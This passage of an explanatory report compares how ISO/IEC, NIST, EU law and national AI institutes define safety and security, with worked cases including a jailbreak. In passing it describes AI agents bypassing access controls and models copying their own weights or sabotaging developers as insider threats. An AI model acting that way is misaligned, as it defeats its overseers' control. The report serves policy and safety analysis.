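# How AI standards bodies define safety, security, robustness, red-teaming and evaluation

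## Who writes AI standards, and why do their definitions matter?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised organisation sets out agreed terms, requirements or methods, so that people who have never met can build, test or buy the same thing. Most standards for artificial intelligence (AI) date from after 2020. Two international bodies in Geneva, a US government agency, and committees in Europe and China all write them. These organisations rely on a few ordinary words, mainly safety, security, robustness, red-teaming and evaluation, but do not always mean the same things by them.

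Suppose two AI developers each publish the sentence "we red-team our models for safety before release". Red-teaming loosely means deliberately trying to make a system fail. One developer hired outside chemists and hackers and gave them six weeks to try to get dangerous instructions from the finished product. The other ran five hundred rude questions through an early version of its model overnight and had a script count the swear words in the replies. Both claims are true in the loose sense, but a customer who wanted to check them would need to know who must attack the system, what they must attack, for how long, and which failures count against safety. A definition in a standard could settle those points if the developers named the standard and its wording was precise enough.

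### The organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which dates from 2017, writes the AI standards. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27), which is much older, writes the information security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, which auditors use to certify companies worldwide. The AI and security specialists therefore work in separate groups, each of which inherited its own glossary.

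The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has no power to regulate AI companies. Its influence comes from guidance that others adopt, especially the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

In Europe, JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, which began in telecommunications and has many companies among its members, runs its own committee on securing AI.

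China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written requirements for generative AI services, and a separate national committee covers AI standards more broadly. Both write in Chinese, which uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security.

### What a definition can oblige anyone to do

These bodies publish several kinds of document. A vocabulary standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) on AI concepts and terms, contains definitions and explanations but no requirements for an auditor to check. A requirements standard lists what an organisation must do. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), for example, which covers how a company manages its AI work. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but committees use it when the technology is still changing or they have not fully agreed. Guidance, such as NIST's framework, offers only advice, so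 a company can say it follows the framework without having to pass a test.

A single document can contain both normative text, which anyone claiming conformity has to follow, and informative text, which only explains. In ISO and IEC documents, the verb "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Examples are informative, and each annex is labelled as normative or informative.

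The drafting rules of ISO and IEC forbid a definition to contain a requirement, even though the clause that holds the definitions is normative. A definition therefore takes effect only through the "shall" statements that use the defined term. For example, a standard might include the requirement "the developer shall test the system for safety". If the committee later narrowed "safety" to cover only physical injury, developers would no longer have to test whether the system helps with fraud, even though the wording of the requirement had not changed.

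Nearly all these documents are voluntary when published, but they can gain legal force in other ways. Legislators can refer to one in a statute, as they did in Texas in 2025, when they gave companies accused under the state's AI law a defence if they had substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, which makes ignoring it a breach. China issues some standards as mandatory (prefix GB) and others as recommended (GB/T). In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law behind it. US law forbids deceptive advertising, so a company that falsely claims to meet a named standard runs a legal risk that it would mostly avoid by just calling its product "safe".

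### Hazards, threats and three cases

Engineers had a working distinction between safety and security long before AI. Safety work starts from hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as a worn brake or a patch of ice, and need not involve ill will. Security work starts from threats, which are usually people who want to steal, spy or break something and who look for a weakness that lets them. The distinction isn't strict, since security standards sometimes count floods and power cuts as threats too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary by a US advocacy group, appeals to everyday usage, in which people speak of safety with things that could be faulty in themselves, like aircraft and nuclear plants, and of security when they fear an attack, as at an airport.

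Engineers have to estimate risk differently when errors are caused by an attacker rather than by chance. Suppose a camera system misreads one image in ten million. If the images arrive by chance, an engineer can multiply that rate by the number of images a fleet's cameras capture and judge whether the result is tolerable. But an attacker who finds an image the system misreads can show it to the camera every time. The average rate is then almost useless, and the engineer has to ask how hard such an image is to find and who would try to find it.

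Harm can come from accidents, misuse or attacks. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters. In an attack, someone targets the system itself to steal it, corrupt it or make it break its rules.

Three invented cases put these words under some strain:

- (a) A driverless car meets thick fog. Its software fails to pick out a pedestrian, and the car hits her. Nobody had tampered with anything.
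- (b) Thieves break into a developer's servers and copy a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that make the model what it is. The developer's own copy runs exactly as before, and so far nobody has come to harm.
- (c) A user argues and role-plays with a chatbot until it drops its safeguards, and then gets instructions for making a poison. The user has attacked the chatbot's rules and misused its knowledge in one conversation.

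The terms are used least consistently for case (c), which people in the field call a jailbreak. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned models. They disagreed about AI safety. Some used it to mean that a system works reliably, such as a self-driving car that stops at red lights, while others included deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks.

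### How the official names moved

Governments have meanwhile been renaming the institutes that test AI models, and the word that keeps disappearing is "safety".

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The focus would exclude bias and freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute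 to do, and that its scientists were not politicians and should not decide what counts as bias.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to accept as it stands because, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, the institute had also worked on AI's capacity to manipulate public opinion and on bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these subjects. But Kyle named AI escaping human control in the Munich speech, so Meyer went too far in suggesting that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at it. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.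 Kyle also wrote that the department was pursuing the work on bias through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance.

The critics had different concerns. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that a pared-back approach risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) was more worried that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" might clear systems for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of the research institute AI Now, wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

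The Center for AI Policy objected that attending only to misuse neglects accidents, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe. Kyle's inclusion of loss of control partly answers the objection, since a system can slip out of control without anyone misusing it, but it does not address ordinary malfunctions in water systems or electricity grids. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), a statement from a technology think tank, criticised the institute from the opposite side, for focusing further on "narrow AI risk" when it could have become an "AI Solutions Institute".

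On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which sits within NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's list of tasks does not contain the word "safety". It includes voluntary agreements with developers, assessments of foreign AI systems, and evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also help to ensure US dominance of international AI standards, so the department plainly regards writing standards as a contest between states.

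Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) gives an advocacy group's view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. The task list partly supports both interpretations, since it keeps testing for dangerous capabilities but omits harm to the public outside national security.

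The international network of these institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST then described its purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety". Its members are nine countries and the European Union. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, which explains little. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more open about the agency's own aims in the network, which it lists as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and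 countering authoritarian influence.

Not every member of the network has changed its own name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists among its contributors a Singapore AI Safety Institute, a Canadian AI Safety Institute and a French institute for "Evaluation and Security". The network finished its first guidance in July 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the guidance covers automated tests of language models and excludes red-team testing. It therefore wouldn't help a developer that had promised to red-team its models work out what the promise requires.

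In September 2026 the Trump administration also renamed the technology itself. President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traced the search for a replacement through "supreme intelligence" and an online poll to a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, in which Trump settled on "Super Intelligence". A week later, an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, though not in statutory ones (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

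Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) keeps the US Code's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that, for now, companies face a terminology problem in their governance programmes but no change in the law.

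The main objection to the name "super intelligence" (SI) is that it already had another meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described it as an existing term of art, and in the AI industry it usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some experts in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) called the name more aspirational than accurate. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the high bar the name implies. Giella found both terms side by side on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy.

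NIST quickly adopted the new term. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on AI under a new heading. Staff last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order, and its menu still has an entry for the "AI Risk Management Framework". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the testing centre's third name and a task list that is nearly the 2025 one with "SI" replacing "AI". NIST gives no reason there for the change.

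Anyone following the centre's work now has to search under AISI, CAISI and CAISSI, and the names are not always applied to the right period. In February 2026, NIST credited CAISI with founding the international network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had that name. The new term also appears in the titles of new documents, such as NIST's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift means the extra ability that a person gains from the technology's help. Under the order's definition, SI covers any AI system, including a spam filter, but a reader who knows "superintelligence" from the research literature would expect the draft to be about machines that outdo humans at everything.

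## What do ISO/IEC and NIST mean by safety and by security?

ISO and IEC defined safety before they had an AI committee. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" (clause 3.14). The guide is a manual for committees that write about safety in any kind of standard. The catalogue entry for the British edition, BSI's *Safety aspects* (2014), lists it as current.

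That definition depends on three others. Harm (3.1) covers injury to people and damage to health, property or the environment. Risk (3.9) combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk (3.15) is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A product can therefore injure people occasionally and still be safe, as most societies think ladders are. An unchanged product can also become unsafe if the public grows less willing to accept the injuries.

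This list of harms is much shorter than the one many people in AI have in mind. It covers a chatbot that talks a teenager into self-harm, because that damages the teenager's health. It doesn't cover a hiring program's bias against women, because the bias injures nobody and damages no property. Whether it covers fraud is unclear, because lost money may not count as damaged property.

The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions. Guide 51 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (3.7) as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", and committees have to consider it when they draft a standard. The examples are elderly people, children and people with disabilities, so the guide's drafters were probably thinking of users who make mistakes, but the wording doesn't exclude users who mean harm. Under the guide's ranking of remedies,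 designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to users, which "shall not be a substitute" for the other measures. If a committee applied this ranking to chatbots, a developer could not deal with poison recipes just by forbidding them in its terms of use.

Clause 4 advises against using "safe" as a label because readers tend to take it as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" over "safe floor-covering". A developer that followed this advice would name the failure it had tested a model for, such as giving out instructions for a nerve agent, rather than write that it had tested the model "for safety".

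### Functional safety and software quality

Engineers use a narrower term, functional safety, when people's safety depends on a control system working correctly. For example, a factory press might have a camera that recognises a hand and stops the machine. If the camera or its software fails, a worker may lose a hand.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) applies this idea to AI. SC 42 wrote it but took the main definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard on electronic safety systems. Clause 3.1 repeats Guide 51's definition of safety word for word. Clause 3.2 defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that "depends on the correct functioning of" the electronic safety systems and other measures that reduce risk. The report covers AI inside the safety function (the camera), ordinary safety devices that guard a machine run by AI, and AI tools for designing safety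 functions.

Two small differences between TR 5469 and Guide 51 could matter in a dispute. TR 5469's definition of harm (3.5) begins with "physical injury" instead of "injury". The definition still includes damage to health, so mental illness can qualify, but a manufacturer could cite the word "physical" to argue otherwise. TR 5469 also bases tolerable risk on "the current state of the art" (clause 5.1), whereas Guide 51 bases it on the values of society. A carmaker that fits the best pedestrian detector in existence has kept up with the state of the art even if the detector misses people in fog, but the public may still find the resulting deaths intolerable.

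TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information and no requirements. SC 42 is now preparing a technical specification in several parts, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence*), and Nemko, a certification company, describes the report as a foundation for it. The project for Part 1, which is to hold the requirements, began in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, a set of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the scope includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". TR 5469 already has a clause on malicious inputs (8.5), so SC 42's safety engineers, and not only the security committee, deal with attacks.

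Software engineers have another definition. ISO/IEC 25010, which lists the qualities of good software, gained safety as a characteristic in its 2023 edition, alongside a separate one for security. *Safety*, a page on a website about this family of standards, gives the wording: the degree to which a product avoids, "under defined conditions", a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The standard divides this into five abilities:

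- keeping operation within safe limits when a hazard arises
- recognising a course of events that could expose people or things to unacceptable risk
- falling back to a safe state after a failure
- warning people early enough for them to react
- staying safe when someone combines the product with other components

The definition now refers to "defined conditions" instead of tolerable risk, and the supplier will often define those conditions. A driverless car whose maker had excluded fog could meet this definition even if owners predictably drove it in fog. A committee applying Guide 51 would have to consider that kind of use.

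### Information security and the AI standards

The usual reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000, from subcommittee SC 27. The 2025 draft of its sixth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, defines information security in clause 3.1 as "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information". Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means that the information is accurate and complete. Availability means that those authorised to use the information can access it when they need it.

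This definition does not mention an attacker. The draft's list of threats includes espionage, sabotage and theft, but also human error, fire, flood and climate change. If a clerk accidentally emails the salary file to the wrong address, or a flood destroys the only server, that is a breach of information security.

The finished text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in July 2026. Many people had used the document as a glossary, but the new foreword says "it is no longer a terminology document". IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, counts 65 definitions removed and 12 remaining. DQS, a certification body, reports that the new edition broadens the definition of information security while building on the same three properties, so the final wording may differ from the draft's. A contract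 that gives terms "the meaning given in ISO/IEC 27000" now needs to name an edition, since many of the definitions it relied on exist only in the old one.

The standards written specifically for AI add little to the definitions of safety and security. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the vocabulary of AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 adopts all of that vocabulary but takes its definition of safety from IEC 61508, which suggests that SC 42 had not found a suitable one in its own glossary. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the management standard, lists safety and security in an informative annex among the objectives a company might set for its AI, but does not formally define safety. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a system for managing its AI, not that the AI meets an agreed threshold for safety. SC 27 has addressed attacks on AI in a separate guidance project, ISO/IEC 27090.

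### NIST: two characteristics and two kinds of incident

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "secure and resilient". NIST borrowed its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness. The definition is almost the same as the one in ISO/IEC 25010, and it includes the phrase "under defined conditions" but leaves open who defines them. NIST calls a system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use, and resilient if it withstands unexpected events or changes. Resilience in this sense is close to robustness. ISO/IEC list flood as a threat to information security, but in NIST's scheme a flood is mainly a matter of resilience.

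NIST also recommends different guidance for safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) observes that the framework refers people working on safety to fields such as transport and healthcare, and people working on security to NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the risk framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It did not call for changes to the wording on "safe" and "secure".

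At a workshop on 14 May 2026, two NIST staff members, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories that describe incidents rather than qualities of AI systems. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system without lawful authority. Their examples include stealing a model, tampering with its training data and feeding it hostile inputs. In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Their examples range from a criminal getting help with a biological weapon to a chatbot making things up or encouraging a user's delusions.

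An attack counts as soon as it puts the system in jeopardy, but misuse or malfunction counts only if it has caused harm. Raunak and Cihon also suggested that NIST might limit which harms count, for instance to those affecting national security and public safety. That limit would probably exclude their own example of the deluded user.

NIST published the findings of the workshop, which more than 400 people attended, as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November bulletin announcing the report, describes the scope as attacks on "SI" systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The heading of the May proposal did not include unintended actions. Their inclusion is consistent with a distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance that NIST published in October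 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. In that guidance, the AI system is the source of a "control incident", which it causes by acting without instruction, while the target of a cybersecurity incident is a system or information, whether or not AI is involved.

NIST classifies AI incidents more by the AI system's role than by anyone's motives. A terrorist using a chatbot as a tutor and a chatbot making up a drug dose fall in the same category, although only the terrorist intends harm. The category matters in practice because NIST plans to update its existing guidelines on responding to cyber incidents to cover attacks on AI, and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

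### Where researchers would draw the line

Many researchers would treat the terrorist and the invented dose as different kinds of problem. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Their notion of harm is wider than Guide 51's because it includes harm to institutions.

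Their best argument is an analogy from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again from what he receives, and if noise has garbled the message, the two will almost certainly differ. But Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob know. Engineers therefore need different tools against deliberate changes than against noise, even though the message may be equally wrong in both cases.

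The test works less well for misuse. Lin and colleagues split misuse into safety problems, such as a patient relying on a model's mistaken medical advice, and security problems, such as an attacker tricking a model into bypassing its filters. If a fraudster simply asks for a persuasive letter and gets one, the harm is intended, so it is hard to call it a failure of safety. But nobody has attacked the data, the algorithms or the operations, so it isn't obviously a failure of security either. Judging by the developer's intent would make both this case and jailbreaks safety problems, since developers intend neither harm, and intent would no longer separate the two words. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues criticise for its breadth, avoids the difficulty by counting malicious use as a safety risk.

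Defining security by intent also gives a different result from the ISO/IEC definition when someone is careless. If an employee leaves a model's weights on a public server by mistake, the weights are no longer confidential, so information security, as SC 27 drafted the definition, has been lost. Under a strict intent test, security hasn't failed until someone acts with hostile intent.

*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies the same test to incident reports. Its accidental cases include a traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, which led British officials to fine an unrelated person. Its intentional cases include a fraud in China that allegedly used face-swapping to get past facial recognition. The article separates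 the two kinds because, after an attack, defenders need to know how the attacker did it, which other products share the weakness and how many people already know about it. If few people know, publishing the details may help the next attacker. This information isn't needed to learn from an accident like the misread shirt, and requiring it on a reporting form would make the facts about who was harmed harder to find.

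That is a good argument for adding questions to a reporting form, but a weaker one for sorting incidents by intent at the start, because on the first day nobody may know whether a failure was an accident. The article partly addresses this problem by calling for a clear way to escalate a case from safety to security. It also treats security as a branch of safety and holds that "all security incidents are harm events". The stolen weights in case (b) don't fit that claim well. The thieves have not yet harmed anyone, unless losing the secret counts as harm to the developer, but most security teams would already call the theft an incident.

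Qi and colleagues also distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. They say the two disciplines have different threat models, meaning assumptions about where harm comes from. Mathematically, safety engineers usually try to minimise the average loss over a fairly stable range of situations. Security engineers treat the problem as a game in which a defender tries to minimise the loss, an attacker tries to maximise it, and each adapts to the other.

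This account handles jailbreaks better because it does not force a choice between safety and security. In 2024, critics dismissed jailbreaks, arguing that a model's bomb-making advice was too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answered that the safeguard is a property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure however poor the advice. If the advice does help someone hurt people, the harm is a safety problem caused by a security failure. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the critics' argument more than the reply.

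Qi and colleagues also worried that academics might call for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include protection against attack, while officials who are used to separating safety from security write rules that leave it out. They gave an example from research funding, where the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries.

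An AI agent that bypasses its operator's access controls without being told to is hard to classify under this division. It threatens its surroundings, which makes it a safety problem, and Qi and colleagues list uncontrolled "rogue" AI under safety. But the average-case methods of safety engineering suit it poorly, because a capable agent may search for a single weakness in the controls, as a human attacker would. The operator has to protect the system and defend against it at the same time. Qi and colleagues accept that safety work increasingly needs to consider adversaries, but the adversaries they discuss in those passages are mostly human attackers.

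*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) draws a similar distinction between protecting the environment and protecting the system. Khlaaf objects that many AI researchers use "safety" to mean value alignment, or designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that engineers would call this a system requirement, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, whereas safety starts from the harm that a system may cause even when it meets its requirements.

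Khlaaf gives the example of a driverless car. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement would be that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the lane requirement every time and still cause a pile-up. Developers who treat "it does what we intended" as proof of safety never have to check whether the intended behaviour causes harm. This agrees with Guide 51, in which a supplier's good intentions do not make a risk tolerable.

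The argument is weaker for general-purpose chatbots. Safety engineers need to know where and how people will use a system before they can list its hazards, and Khlaaf concedes that the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate unless their use is defined in this way. The proposed remedy is to borrow a practice from makers of driverless cars, who specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work. A hospital could write one for a scheduling assistant, but for a chatbot that the public can ask about anything, the list would either be endless or leave out things people clearly use it for.

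Khlaaf also goes too far in denying that alignment is part of safety at all. When an agent pursues goals that its makers never gave it, the mismatch is the hazard. A well-written safety requirement is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it.

### Sorting the three cases

The definitions agree on the theft and diverge on the other two cases, most of all on the jailbreak.

| Case | ISO/IEC | NIST's proposed incident categories |
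|---|---|---|
| (a) A driverless car hits a pedestrian in fog | Safety; the car is unsafe only if the risk was above the tolerable level | AI-induced incident: malfunction |
| (b) Thieves copy a model's weights | Information security: loss of confidentiality | AI cybersecurity incident: model theft |
| (c) A user talks a chatbot into giving poison instructions | Safety, if this is reasonably foreseeable misuse; a poor fit for information security | Either category, depending on whether the safeguards count as a security property |

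In case (a), the pedestrian has suffered harm on anyone's definition. But for ISO/IEC, whether the car was safe depends on how likely such collisions are, how bad they are and what society accepts, so one collision does not settle it. Engineers might also deny that functional safety had failed, because nothing broke; the detector had reached the limit of what it could do. ISO/IEC TR 5469 points to a different standard, ISO 21448, for such limits. Under NIST's proposal, the harm is enough to make the crash an AI incident, while ISO/IEC could still consider the car safe and treat the crash as one of its residual risks.

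Case (b) is a security failure under either body's approach, even if no one is injured. Raunak and Cihon explicitly list model theft, and the weights are information the developer was keeping confidential. Guide 51 applies less clearly because no harm has occurred yet, though a safety engineer could reasonably say that the risk has risen if the thieves can remove the model's safeguards.

Case (c) comes under Guide 51 if a committee accepts that arguing with a chatbot until it complies is "readily predictable human behaviour", which would be difficult to deny after several years of jailbreaks. The case fits information security less well. The user has not altered any records or locked anyone out, and general knowledge about poisons was not the developer's secret. Confidentiality would have to be stretched to cover anything the developer did not want the model to disclose.

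Under NIST's proposal, the conversation matches an example on each list, because hostile inputs are an attack and helping a criminal is misuse. NIST's taxonomy of attacks includes jailbreaks, which favours calling it an attack. But Raunak and Cihon reserve the AI-induced category for harm that does not come from a compromise of security properties, so an incident team would have to decide whether the chatbot's safeguards are a security property. If they are, an incident occurs as soon as the chatbot complies; otherwise, it occurs only when the instructions have led to harm.

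## What do EU law and European standards mean by safety and cybersecurity?

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software and some medical devices, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. It uses the word "safety" throughout but never defines it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, whose text predates the 2026 amendments, lists 68 definitions, but none for safety, security or cybersecurity.

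Readers therefore have to infer the meaning from context. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm, but does not define harm. A recital, one of the non-binding opening paragraphs that explain the law, mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The binding articles usually name health, safety and fundamental rights as the things to protect. The rights are those in the EU's Charter, which include privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

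This makes the Act cover many more harms than Guide 51 does. For example, a hiring program's bias against women falls outside the guide's definition but interferes with the right not to suffer discrimination. The word "safety" probably has no broader meaning in the Act, though, because legislators who thought it included discrimination would have had little reason to list fundamental rights as well. A developer that has tested its hiring software only "for safety" may therefore have dealt with only one of the three items the Act lists, and probably the least important one for that product.

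### Safety components, serious incidents and systemic risk

The narrow sense is clearest in the definition of a "safety component" (point 14). This is a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The definition does not mention fundamental rights. An AI system used as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

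The European Parliament and Council amended this definition in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. According to recital 7, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) determines that purpose. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends do not qualify.

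The legislators kept the second half of the definition and added Article 6(1b), which brings back under the high-risk rules any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Without these provisions, the change would let companies avoid the rules by describing their products modestly. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, if a fault could move the lift while someone is stepping out, but not if the worst it can do is send the lift to the wrong floor.

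A "serious incident" (point 49) covers more kinds of harm. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring program can therefore cause a serious incident without physically harming anyone if its bias breaks equality law. Like NIST's proposed category of AI-induced incidents, the definition depends on results, so a near miss doesn't count.

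The third term, "systemic risk" (point 65), applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to their "high-impact capabilities", able to spread widely, and significant for the EU market. It can be significant because of the models' reach or because of their actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Safety is one of five items in this list and is separate from public security. "Society as a whole" has no obvious limit and could cover the mass manipulation of voters, which Guide 51's definition of harm would not.

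### What the Code of Practice puts under each word

Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out how they can do this. Its Safety and Security chapter covers safety and security in separate commitments.

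Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) make the model's behaviour less dangerous or limit who can use it. Examples include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it first to vetted users. The chapter requires these measures to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to remove the model's refusals).

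Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that this covers physical security and insider risks as well as hacking. Each company must name the attackers it intends to withstand, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. It therefore has to list foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, though a leading developer would find it hard to claim that it doesn't. The insider threats include the model itself, which might copy its own weights to an outside server or sabotage its developer's work. A company need not apply these measures to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

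The chapter separates safety from security much as Qi and colleagues did. Safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means protecting the system from attackers. The distinction doesn't depend on intent, since safety mitigations have to resist jailbreaks even though these are deliberate. An AI that copies itself was hard to place in Qi and colleagues' scheme. In the Code it falls under both safety and security, because the weights need protecting and loss of control is a systemic risk that safety mitigations have to reduce.

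"Safety" is also much broader here than in the Act's list of three. Every company that signs the chapter has to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Safety mitigations address all four, so they include stopping people from using the model to attack a hospital's computers. Security includes stopping people from breaking into the developer's own computers. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the same two headings in a template for companies' safety frameworks, so the usage may well spread.

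### How a definition gains legal force

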